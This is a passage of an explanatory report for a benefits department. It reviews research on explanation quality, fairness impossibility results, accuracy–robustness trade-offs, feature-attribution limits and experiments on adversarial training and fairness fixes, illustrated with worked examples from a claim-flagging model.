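None of these tests involves the official who reads the explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested on 200 people whether more accurate explanations lead to better understanding. Participants saw wavy curves and predicted whether an AI would put each in class A or class B. A peak or a valley in the curve decided the class, and a highlighted area was supposed to show where it was. The highlight covered all of the right place for one group, and 85%, 70% or 55% of it for the others. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 without it.

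| Overlap with the right place | Average share predicted correctly | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not compared here |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%. Participants did clearly worse at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Below 70%, worse explanations made little further difference, probably because participants were already close to guessing. Raising a faithfulness score may therefore not help users if even the higher score is too low to be useful.

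Correct explanations weren't enough either. Only 23 of the 51 people who saw them predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern that the AI used. People's own opinions of whether they understood the AI were even less reliable, since more than a third of those with the worst explanations agreed that they did. A department that tested explanations by asking officials whether they understood them could get a good result even if the explanations were badly wrong.

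Baer and colleagues simulated the AI, which gave them exact control over the explanations but made the experiment less realistic, because the simulated AI followed one simple rule and never made a mistake. Every participant saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

Officials who check flags need to notice when the model is wrong, and explanations often don't help them do so. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, they answered correctly 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM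 Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction did better than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

How much explanations help people seems to depend heavily on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people to spot deceptive texts but hardly helped them to judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little that people couldn't already see. By this reasoning, a benefits official would gain more from an explanation that pointed to an inconsistency between two old records than from one that repeated the income on the form.

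### Why standards set few pass marks

A pass mark requires a measurement that different testers can repeat and a reason to think that a higher score is better. Explainability tests often lack both. The result of the removal test depends on what replaces the removed input, and Baer and colleagues found that higher faithfulness doesn't always improve understanding. A developer and a claimant also need different explanations. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that there is still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability.

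ISO/IEC (2025) published the international specification TS 6254 in September to describe explainability methods and advise on where they apply. It sets out what users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people affected may want from an explanation, and covers explainability at each stage from a system's first design to its retirement. Of the methods it classifies, some analyse a model's errors and behaviour, some explain a finished model, and others build explanation into the model or its task. An annex covers risks such as confirmation bias, information overload and explanations that are too persuasive.

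The definitions in the draft would make a strict pass mark difficult because either a rationale or a justification can count as an explanation. ISO/IEC defines a rationale as identifying what actually affected a decision, while a justification is enough to support the decision but may have played no part in it. The reasons a language model writes for its own answer could be a justification without being a rationale, so an assessor who needs faithful explanations has to ask explicitly for a rationale.

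National frameworks mostly leave organisations to judge their own explainability results. The UK framework gives the example of a feature that accounts for 40% of a model's decisions; experts then judge whether that is sensible. The AI Verify Foundation's website lists ten checks for robustness but only one for explainability, which is about documenting why a company chose a less explainable model. The full framework also has a technical test in which companies calculate how much each feature contributes, but its metric is "values obtained from technical tools", so any values would satisfy it. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) likewise stated that the toolkit set no pass or fail.

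Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, so that readers at least know the assumptions behind an attribution. The department could also set its own pass mark for a test with officials. It could take 400 wrongly flagged claims from the test data, mix them with rightly flagged ones, and show officials the explanation for only half of the claims. If officials cleared about half of the wrong flags, the margin of error on the difference in clearance rates with and without explanations would be roughly ten percentage points, or more if individual officials differed a lot. The department should compare the results for groups A and B, because explanations can be less useful for one group than for another.

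## What mathematics proves about conflicts between the properties

A department could run sound tests of accuracy, bias, robustness and explainability and find no model that passes them all, either because its developers haven't found the right one yet or because none exists. Mathematicians have proved that some combinations of results are impossible, but each proof depends on assumptions about the data, the model or the labels, and these don't hold for every system.

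### Unequal base rates force unequal errors

The benefits model has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% in both groups, but it wrongly flags 5.6% of correct claims in group A and 12.5% in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this has to happen. If a group has N claims and a base rate of p, it has pN incorrect claims, and the model rightly flags recall × pN of them. At a precision of 60%, 40 wrong flags accompany every 60 right ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of right ones times (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing by the (1 − p)N correct claims gives

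false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

The false positive rate is (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.75 = 5.6% for group A and (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.75 = 12.5% for group B. Only the base rates differ, so the department can lower group B's false positive rate only by changing precision or recall for that group.

| Group and option | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
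|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5.6% | 75% | 60% |
| Group B now | 12.5% | 75% | 60% |
| Group B, matching A's false positive rate and precision | 5.6% | 33% | 60% |
| Group B, matching A's false positive rate and recall | 5.6% | 75% | 77% |
| Group B, with 100 wrong and 50 right flags removed | 6.3% | 63% | 71% |

If the department keeps precision at 60%, the model will find only 133 of group B's 400 incorrect claims. Keeping recall at 75% would require better information about group B, because a higher threshold removes correct flags as well as wrong ones. The last row shows the threshold change from the original example, which almost equalises the false positive rates but makes precision and recall differ between the groups. The department could also match the rates by wrongly flagging 500 more claims in group A, but that would help nobody.

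Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With precision held at 59% for both groups, the tool could have lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate only by missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may sometimes be better, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

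The formula is arithmetic, so it holds whether or not the labels are correct. Chouldechova warns that many offenders are never identified. If police catch offenders more often in one group, the recorded base rates are misleading.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores behind the flags. They consider three conditions, which for the benefits model would be:

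- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- Correct claims have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- Incorrect claims have the same average score, y, in both groups.

If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of incorrect claims, so the average score in each group equals its base rate. This gives one equation for each group:

group A: 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1

group B: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

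The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, including a useless model that gives every claim the same score. When the model is imperfect and the base rates differ, at least one condition fails. For example, if incorrect claims averaged 0.6 in both groups, calibration would require correct claims to average 0.04 in group A and 0.10 in group B.

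Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including an official's judgement. It doesn't determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. A model can satisfy the two conditions on averages if it doesn't have to be calibrated.

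### Accuracy and robustness

The base-rate results concern measures of the same decisions. A conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on which features a model uses and how far an opponent can change them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an artificial data set in which no classifier can do very well at both, even with unlimited training data. The right answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees two kinds of feature:

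- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, because its standard deviation is just 0.01. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

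Now let an opponent change every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η. This is enough to move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, so that they indicate the wrong answer. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the same change can't reverse its sign. Tsipras and colleagues proved that against such an opponent, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × δ.

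With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. Counting 100 typical cases shows why. The strong feature is wrong in five of them. A classifier that makes only one error gets at least four of those five right, so it follows the weak features at least 80% of the time when the two kinds disagree. The opponent reverses the weak features in the 95 cases where the strong feature is right. These now look like the original disagreements, so the classifier gets at most 20% of them right, which is 19. In the other five cases, both kinds of feature now indicate the wrong answer.

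The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as accuracy falls, reaching 76% for a classifier that is 96% accurate. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures, so in this example lowering accuracy from 99% to 95% raises robust accuracy by at least 76 points. A department that expects claimants to manipulate their forms might gladly accept that trade-off.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images aren't like this artificial data. For each training image in four standard collections, they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one colour value.

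| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The distances are about 3 to 36 times the usual attack size, excluding a handful of duplicate and very noisy images in the last two collections. Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and withstands changes up to r. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's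 answer stays the same.

Both theorems are correct, and they don't contradict each other because they assume different data. In the artificial data, the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features follow bell curves, which have no endpoints. The opponent is also strong enough to swap the two classes' averages on the weak features, whereas the usual attacks on images make changes much smaller than the distances between classes.

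The proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists doesn't show developers how to train one. Developers would need to know every possible member of each class, and Yang and colleagues could measure distances only between collected images. In their experiments, robust networks lost accuracy, which they attribute largely to poor generalisation. One network classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty and emphasises the amount of training data. Yang and colleagues also cite an example in which a classifier with both properties exists but is far harder to compute than one that is only accurate.

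Benefit claims are a harder case than photographs, because claimants just below and just above the savings limit need different answers. An opponent who can change the savings figure by £10 can make £4,990 and £5,010 both appear as £5,000, and no classifier can then get both claims right. An honest claimant and a dishonest one can also submit identical forms. The distance between the classes is then zero, so Yang and colleagues' theorem gives the department no guarantee.

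### Accuracy and fairness when the data are biased

A fairness rule limits which models developers can choose, so on a given set of labels, the best model that obeys the rule can't be more accurate than the best model overall. Researchers have therefore often assumed that fairness requires giving up some accuracy. But if the labels are wrong for one group, a model's predictions count as correct when they repeat those errors.

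In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) ran a simulation with data based on the COMPAS records. They created unbiased labels, added bias to produce a second set, and trained models with varying degrees of fairness. The fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. Fairness doesn't guarantee accuracy even on unbiased labels, because a model that guesses at random is also fair.

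The same reversal can occur with the benefits model. In the label-bias example, officials passed 400 of the 1,200 incorrect claims in group A. The model finds only half of the 1,200, and its recorded accuracy is 91%, but its true accuracy is 87%. Suppose the department then improves the model so that it also flags 300 of the 400 claims that officials missed.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
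| True recall in group A | 50% | 75% |
| True recall in group B | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy by official records | 91% | 88% |
| True accuracy | 87% | 90% |

The repair actually raises accuracy by three points and makes recall equal, but accuracy measured against the official records falls by three points. An assessor who had only those records would report a trade-off that doesn't exist.

Wick and colleagues assume that the true labels don't depend on a person's group, and they warn that their conclusions don't apply when this assumption is false. If the true base rates are 10% and 20%, even a perfect model flags a larger share of group B and fails demographic parity. Making the flag rates equal would then cause at least 200 errors in the 10,000 claims, so accuracy could not exceed 98% even with perfect labels.

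The choice of fairness measure also matters when labels are biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, under stated conditions, developers who train on biased labels can still find the most accurate classifier for the true labels if they require equal recall across groups. Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, can rule out that classifier. A perfect benefits model would flag all 1,200 incorrect claims in group A, but 400 of those flags would count as errors in the official records. Its recorded recall would be 100% in both groups, but its recorded false positive rate would be 5.6% in group A and zero in group B, so it would fail a test of equalized odds.

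Most of this evidence is theoretical or simulated, because real data sets seldom have both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) reports the same reversal on a school performance data set that has both kinds of label.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, consider a different fault, in which the labels are right but the features are noisier for one group, so its positive and negative cases are harder to separate. They measure separability by Chernoff information, which approximates how quickly the best classifier's error rate shrinks as the cases become easier to tell apart. In one of their examples, scores for negative and positive cases follow bell curves centred at 1 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best threshold is 2.5, which misclassifies 6.7% of cases.

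Suppose another group's records are noisier, so its centres are only 2 apart. The best threshold for this group misclassifies 15.9% of cases. To miss only 6.7% of positive cases, as in the first group, the department would have to lower the threshold until it wrongly flagged 30.9% of negative cases, which would raise the group's overall error to 18.8%. Equalising recall therefore reduces accuracy, even though every label is correct.

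Dutta and colleagues proved that such a cost arises whenever one group's cases are less separable and developers adjust the best classifier to make recall equal. They also proved that there are always "ideal" data for which a fair classifier is the most accurate one. This second result shows only that such data can exist mathematically, so a department would need other evidence to conclude that they describe its claimants. Their third theorem is more useful in practice because it gives a condition under which collecting more features makes the cases more separable and reduces the trade-off. The remedy for biased labels is to recheck past decisions, and the remedy for noisy features is to collect better information about the group.

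### What attributions can't reveal

Reviewers sometimes use attributions to check for bias or shortcuts, so a limit on attributions also limits those checks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's score for an input and its average score. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own effect.

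Suppose a tester uses such a method to decide whether a model's score would rise or fall if a claimant's income were slightly higher. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the tester is guaranteed a probability s of recognising a rising score, the guaranteed probability of recognising a falling score is at most 1 − s, so the method guarantees no better results than random guessing.

A model that uses only income shows how this can happen. If it scores a claim at 0.60 and its average score is 0.12, completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.48. But the score could be rising or falling as income increases at that point. Developers could build either kind of model and keep the average at 0.12 by adjusting scores at distant incomes. In their proof, Bilodeau and colleagues extend this idea by constructing a model for any combination of attribution and behaviour near a given case.

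The theorem assumes that the model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are, and that the feature can take many values. It also requires a test to work for every such model, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for the models developers usually train. But Bilodeau and colleagues found a similar problem in a family of very simple curves. The attribution had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves. Attributions work for linear models, and a model's gradient correctly describes the effect of extremely small changes.

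Group membership in the benefits example has only two values, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. An attribution can still hide its effect. Suppose a simple model gives these scores, a fifth of claims are on paper, a fifth come from group B, and the two features are independent:

| | Paper claim | Online claim |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The average score is 0.14. For a paper claim from group B, learning the group before the form (paper or online) raises the average from 0.14 to 0.22, and learning it after the form lowers the average from 0.38 to 0.30. The two changes cancel out, so the group's Shapley value is zero. But the same claim from group A would score 0.40, and online claims score four times as high in group B as in group A, so a reviewer would be wrong to pass the model because of the zero.

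Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and answering it by running the model repeatedly. Here the reviewer could change the group on each claim and compare the scores. This takes more computation, but the verdict no longer depends on the attribution.

### Trade-offs as conflicting demands for stability

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution*, trace many of these conflicts to demands for stability that a model can't always meet together. The demands differ in what changes:

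- For fairness, the change is to a person's group.
- For robustness, it is to the setting, such as a move to another hospital.
- For privacy, it is the addition or removal of one person's training record.
- For explainability, outputs should ignore irrelevant changes but respond predictably to relevant ones.

Accuracy on existing data involves no such demand, because any feature that predicts the answer helps. If that feature differs between groups or hospitals, using it helps accuracy but hurts fairness or robustness. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' data are like this, and so is the paper form in the benefits example.

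Binkyte and colleagues argue that developers who know what causes what can reduce such conflicts by blocking only the harmful influences. To illustrate this, they simulated 6,000 hospital patients and predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days. In the simulation, age affected laboratory results and insurance type, and all three affected readmission, as did hospital policy. Each hospital left a measurement artefact in its records that had no effect on patients.

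The team decided in advance which influences a model could use. Age could affect predictions through laboratory results, but not directly or through insurance. Hospital policy was legitimate information, while the artefact was a shortcut. They then compared five methods:

| Method | What it did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Used age, laboratory results, insurance and the artefact | Competitive accuracy, but worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
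| Privacy noise | Added random noise to every feature | Lost accuracy and still leaked insurance type |
| Fairness penalty | Removed age and penalised different average predictions by age group | Improved fairness, but lost accuracy and relied more on the artefact |
| Partial causal method | Varied insurance artificially and trained on six hospital settings | Best on a hospital left out of training |
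| Full causal method | Used only laboratory results and the hospital's identity | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The fairness penalty couldn't distinguish age's legitimate effect through laboratory results from its effect through insurance, so it weakened both. The model's predictions then depended more on the artefact, which means the attempt to pass the bias track strengthened a shortcut that matters for the explainability track.

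The simulation is weak evidence that causal methods are better. It uses one invented linear model with one set of parameters. The full causal method received the true causal diagram, which a real hospital would have to work out. It was also the only method that received the hospital's identity, which may explain some of its advantage in accuracy. The explainability score is the share of variation in predictions that comes from approved features, so a method that uses only those features automatically gets a perfect score. Fairness and privacy both depend on insurance in this simulation, so they are easy to improve together. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the simulation as an illustration.

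Causal knowledge also can't remove every conflict. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect causal model can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate for both groups. A causal diagram could help the benefits department more modestly, by showing that the paper form is a shared cause of failures in several tracks.

### Which conflicts are unavoidable

The conflicts in the table's first two rows are unavoidable as long as their conditions hold. The others depend on the data or the method.

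| Conflict | Conditions | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal precision, recall and false positive rates in two groups | Base rates differ and the model is imperfect but finds some true cases | Equal base rates or perfect prediction |
| Perfect accuracy and perfect robustness | An allowed change can make cases with different right answers look identical | Limits on what an opponent can change, or features that are harder to alter |
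| Accuracy and robustness for well-separated classes | Training doesn't generalise well enough | More training data or better methods |
| Recorded accuracy and fairness | Labels are biased against or in favour of a group | Corrected labels |
| Accuracy and equal recall | Features are noisier for one group | More informative features |
| Attributions and reliable answers about small changes | The method is complete and linear, and the model is flexible | Direct queries or a simpler model |

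An assessor who meets an unavoidable conflict should ask the department which measure it chose to give up, and why. For other conflicts, the assessor should first ask whether better labels, features or methods would make the choice unnecessary.

Labeling errors can also make a real conflict look larger than it is. In the example where officials missed 400 incorrect claims, group A's true base rate is 15%. A model with 60% precision and 75% recall in both groups would have a false positive rate of 8.8% in group A and 12.5% in the other group. The gap would be 3.7 percentage points instead of 6.9, so the department should check its labels before deciding how much recall to give up.

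## Experiments that change one property and measure the others

Proofs show when a conflict between properties must occur, but not how large it is in the models people build. To measure it, researchers train a model with and without a change meant to improve one property, then test both versions for the others. Many of the best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2022, and later work has narrowed several of their conclusions.

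### Adversarial training and uneven robustness

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs, usually makes the model more robust on average.

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined the figures that make up that average. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 twice, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs, with equal numbers in each of ten classes. Their attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

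| Class | Ordinary training: error on unaltered images | Adversarial training: error on unaltered images | Adversarial training: error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

(The paper also gives the cat error after adversarial training as 32.8% and 33.8%.) Under attack, the ordinary network got every image in every class wrong, so adversarial training helped all four classes. But it helped cars far more than cats, and it tripled the cat error on unaltered images. An assessor who compared only errors under attack would have found the ordinary network perfectly even across classes, because it got every image wrong. Xu and colleagues saw similar unevenness with another network design, with photographs of house numbers and with randomised smoothing.

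The paper explains the effect with two classes of data, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Suppose the classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves, the compact class centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1 and the spread-out class centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of −0.34 then gives the fewest errors. If an opponent can move any score by up to 1 towards the other class, the centres are effectively −1 and 1, and the best threshold moves to 0.24, further into the spread-out class.

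| Error rate | Threshold −0.34 | Threshold 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Compact class, unaltered | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Spread-out class, unaltered | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Compact class, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Spread-out class, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average, under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The average error under attack falls, so a robustness team would report an improvement, even though the spread-out class does worse both with and without an attack. The effect was milder in the photographs, where even images of cats became somewhat harder to attack.

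In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a robustness score for each class in 22 published models built to resist attacks. The score is based on how far the model's confidence in the right answer exceeds its confidence in the next best answer. Models with higher overall scores tended to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models.

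The weakest class can score higher even when the gap is larger. One of the lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 models had an overall score of 0.105, a gap of 0.111 and a weakest-class score of 0.047. The highest-scoring model had 0.526, 0.319 and 0.335. Its gap was almost three times as large, but its weakest class scored seven times as high, and the differences between classes were smaller relative to the overall score. The scale of the scores may also explain part of the pattern. Two of the models withstood a standard set of attacks on about 73% of images, yet one scored 0.105 and the other 0.488, presumably because the second gives more confident outputs. Higher confidence would increase both the scores and the gaps. Shah and colleagues also compared different finished models rather than the same model before and after adversarial training, so their results can't replace the original experiment.

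### Does the same happen to groups of people?

Cats and cars are classes of answer, as are correct and incorrect claims in the benefits example. A difference in robustness between such classes is not in itself bias, but it becomes bias if one group of people has more of the hard cases or if its cases lie closer to the threshold.

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) measured whether robustness differs between groups of people. They trained networks to guess age groups from photographs in the UTKFace collection, a task they consider flawed, and estimated how much each photograph had to change before the network's answer changed. Photographs of people the collection labels as Black generally needed smaller changes, and those of people it labels as Asian needed larger ones. Networks first trained on a general photo collection already showed some of these differences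 after one pass through the face photographs, so developers may introduce the problem by starting from a ready-made model.

An ordinary bias test can completely miss differences in robustness between groups. In an illustration by Nanda and colleagues, two classifiers are both 100% accurate for two groups. A small change to the input can flip the first classifier's predictions for 70% of cases in one group and 30% in the other. The same change can flip the second classifier's predictions for 30% of cases in both groups.

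The measurements are rough because nobody can calculate exactly how far an input must move before a large network changes its answer. The team checked its methods on a simple model for which this distance is known. Across 151 classes and groups, estimates from attacks correctly identified the more robust side 125 times, and those from randomised smoothing only 101 times. Guessing would be right about half the time, so smoothing is weak evidence of which group is less robust.

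Nanda and colleagues showed that robustness can differ by race, but they trained their networks in the ordinary way, so they didn't test whether adversarial training causes or widens the difference. Rivas and Frank (2026) come closer to answering that in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. They used 45,222 records from Adult, an old census data set, to predict who earned over $50,000. They withheld each person's sex from the models and used it to measure bias. An attack could change six numerical fields, such as age and hours worked, but not categories such as occupation.

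The table gives averages over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negative cases classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The gaps are men's rate minus women's, in percentage points. The two attack columns use the strongest attack tested. In the rows with a fairness limit, training also restricted the difference between men's and women's average scores.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy under attack | Gap in positive predictions | Same gap under attack | Recall gap |
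|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 12.2 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with fairness limit | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 |
| Small neural network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Small neural network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
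| Small neural network, adversarial with fairness limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

Adversarial training hardly changed the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, when the models were not under attack. Attacks widened this gap by about five points in the ordinary models but by less than one point in the adversarially trained ones.

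In the logistic regression, however, adversarial training widened the recall gap from 12.2 to 17.3 points. Results varied by four or five points between runs, so three runs are too few to be sure of this effect. But Rivas and Frank also cite a 2021 experiment by Sooksatra and Rivas on the same data, in which adversarial training worsened a measure based on equalized odds. A department that made its benefits model more robust and then checked only flag rates could miss the kind of harm these two results suggest.

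### Remedies for uneven robustness

Xu and colleagues also proposed a remedy for the problem they reported. Their method, Fair Robust Learning, regularly checks each class's errors on separate validation data. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set limit, such as five points, the method gives that class more weight in training, trains the model against larger changes to that class's examples, or does both.

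| Error rate | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | House numbers before | House numbers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, unaltered images | 15.5% | 17.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Worst class, unaltered images | 33.8% | 26.8% | 19.8% | 12.8% |
| Average, under attack | 56.4% | 52.7% | 46.4% | 43.9% |
| Worst class, under attack | 82.7% | 69.5% | 73.7% | 64.0% |

These figures are for the version that does both. It lost 1.5 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on house numbers. Weighting alone was less effective against attacks. When the team gave extra weight to attack-related errors on pictures of deer, the network made fewer of those errors but more errors on unaltered deer pictures. Training against larger changes avoided that increase.

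A worst-class error of nearly 70% is still poor, and researchers have kept looking for better methods. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) optimises the class weights and the model together, while *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) adds a penalty based on which classes the model confuses under attack. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) replaces single right answers with soft labels, which spread probability over several classes. All three aim to even out robustness across classes, so a department that wants equal robustness for groups A and B would have to adapt such a method and would need to know each person's group during training.

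### When fairness fixes cost little accuracy

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tests fairness fixes on four problems in which a programme can help only a limited number of cases. Three came from work with governments, and the fourth, on crowdfunding, uses public data.

| Problem | Capacity | Groups compared |
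|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 people | White and non-white people |
| Safety inspections of apartment buildings, San Jose | Fewer than the city's 4,500 properties a year | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Over-age students and others |
| Help for school crowdfunding requests likely to fail, United States | 1,000 requests | Schools with more and less poverty |

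Rodolfa and colleagues lowered the threshold for the group with lower recall and raised it for the other group until recall was equal, keeping the list the same length as before. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on data from a later period, as a real programme would have to.

Before the fix, recall differed a lot between groups in every problem. In the jail data, the models the team would otherwise have chosen had 40% to 100% higher recall for white people than for Black people. The fix made recall nearly equal for the two groups. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of the jail data, were less stable. The team tried picking the best model for each group separately, but this took more work and gave no better results.

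A fix like this can have little effect on precision because it replaces only people near the cut-off, whose scores are similar. Suppose the Kansas programme replaced 50 of the 500 people on its list. If 40% of those removed and 36% of those added would have returned to jail, the list would lose 20 true cases and gain 18, and precision would fall by 0.4 percentage points. Precision would fall further if the scores dropped steeply below the cut-off, or if one group had few true cases left to find.

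These programmes offer help, so the main harm is missing someone who needs it. Rodolfa and colleagues note that false positives matter more when a decision punishes people, and the benefits model is closer to the punitive case. It already has 75% recall in both groups, so their fix would change nothing, and correct claimants in group B would still be flagged more than twice as often as those in group A.

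### When they cost more

The result was different in the census experiment, where adding the fairness limit to adversarial training roughly halved the gap in positive predictions but lowered balanced accuracy by 4.9 points for the logistic regression and 3.2 points for the neural network. A plain fairness penalty also reduced accuracy on the simulated hospital data of Binkyte and colleagues.

The two findings are compatible because the studies used different fixes and different measures of fairness and accuracy. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall, a standard an accurate model can meet whatever the base rates. Rivas and Frank pushed towards equal rates of positive predictions, which even a perfect model won't produce when base rates differ. Rodolfa and colleagues adjusted thresholds after training and measured precision on a list of fixed length, while Rivas and Frank changed the training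 itself and measured balanced accuracy over everyone. Rivas and Frank didn't try recall-equalising thresholds, so their experiment limits how far the optimistic result extends but doesn't overturn it. An assessor therefore can't judge whether fairness reduces accuracy without knowing which measure of fairness, which fix and which measure of accuracy are meant.

The census models also show that reducing one measure of bias can worsen another. With the strictest fairness limit and the strongest attack, the logistic regression's gap in positive predictions fell to 0.25 points, which made it the best model of the series on demographic parity. But its balanced accuracy dropped to 59%, and its recall was now about 20 points higher for women than for men.

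Much of the improvement came from giving men fewer positive predictions. With the moderate limit used in the table, the logistic regression's rate of positive predictions fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by only about one point for women. Whether that is fairer depends on what a positive prediction is used for. Hardly anyone gains if it is used to grant loans. But a department that uses it to select benefit claims for checks may want to check the group with more flags less often, provided it can accept the lost recall.

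### Fairness fixes and robustness

A fairness fix can also make a model easier to attack. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) reports this for several vision tasks, network designs and fairness methods. It happens because enforcing fairness can move the model's dividing line closer to the training cases, so a smaller change can push a case across it. Cresswell adds that the groups a fix is meant to help can be the ones it makes more vulnerable.

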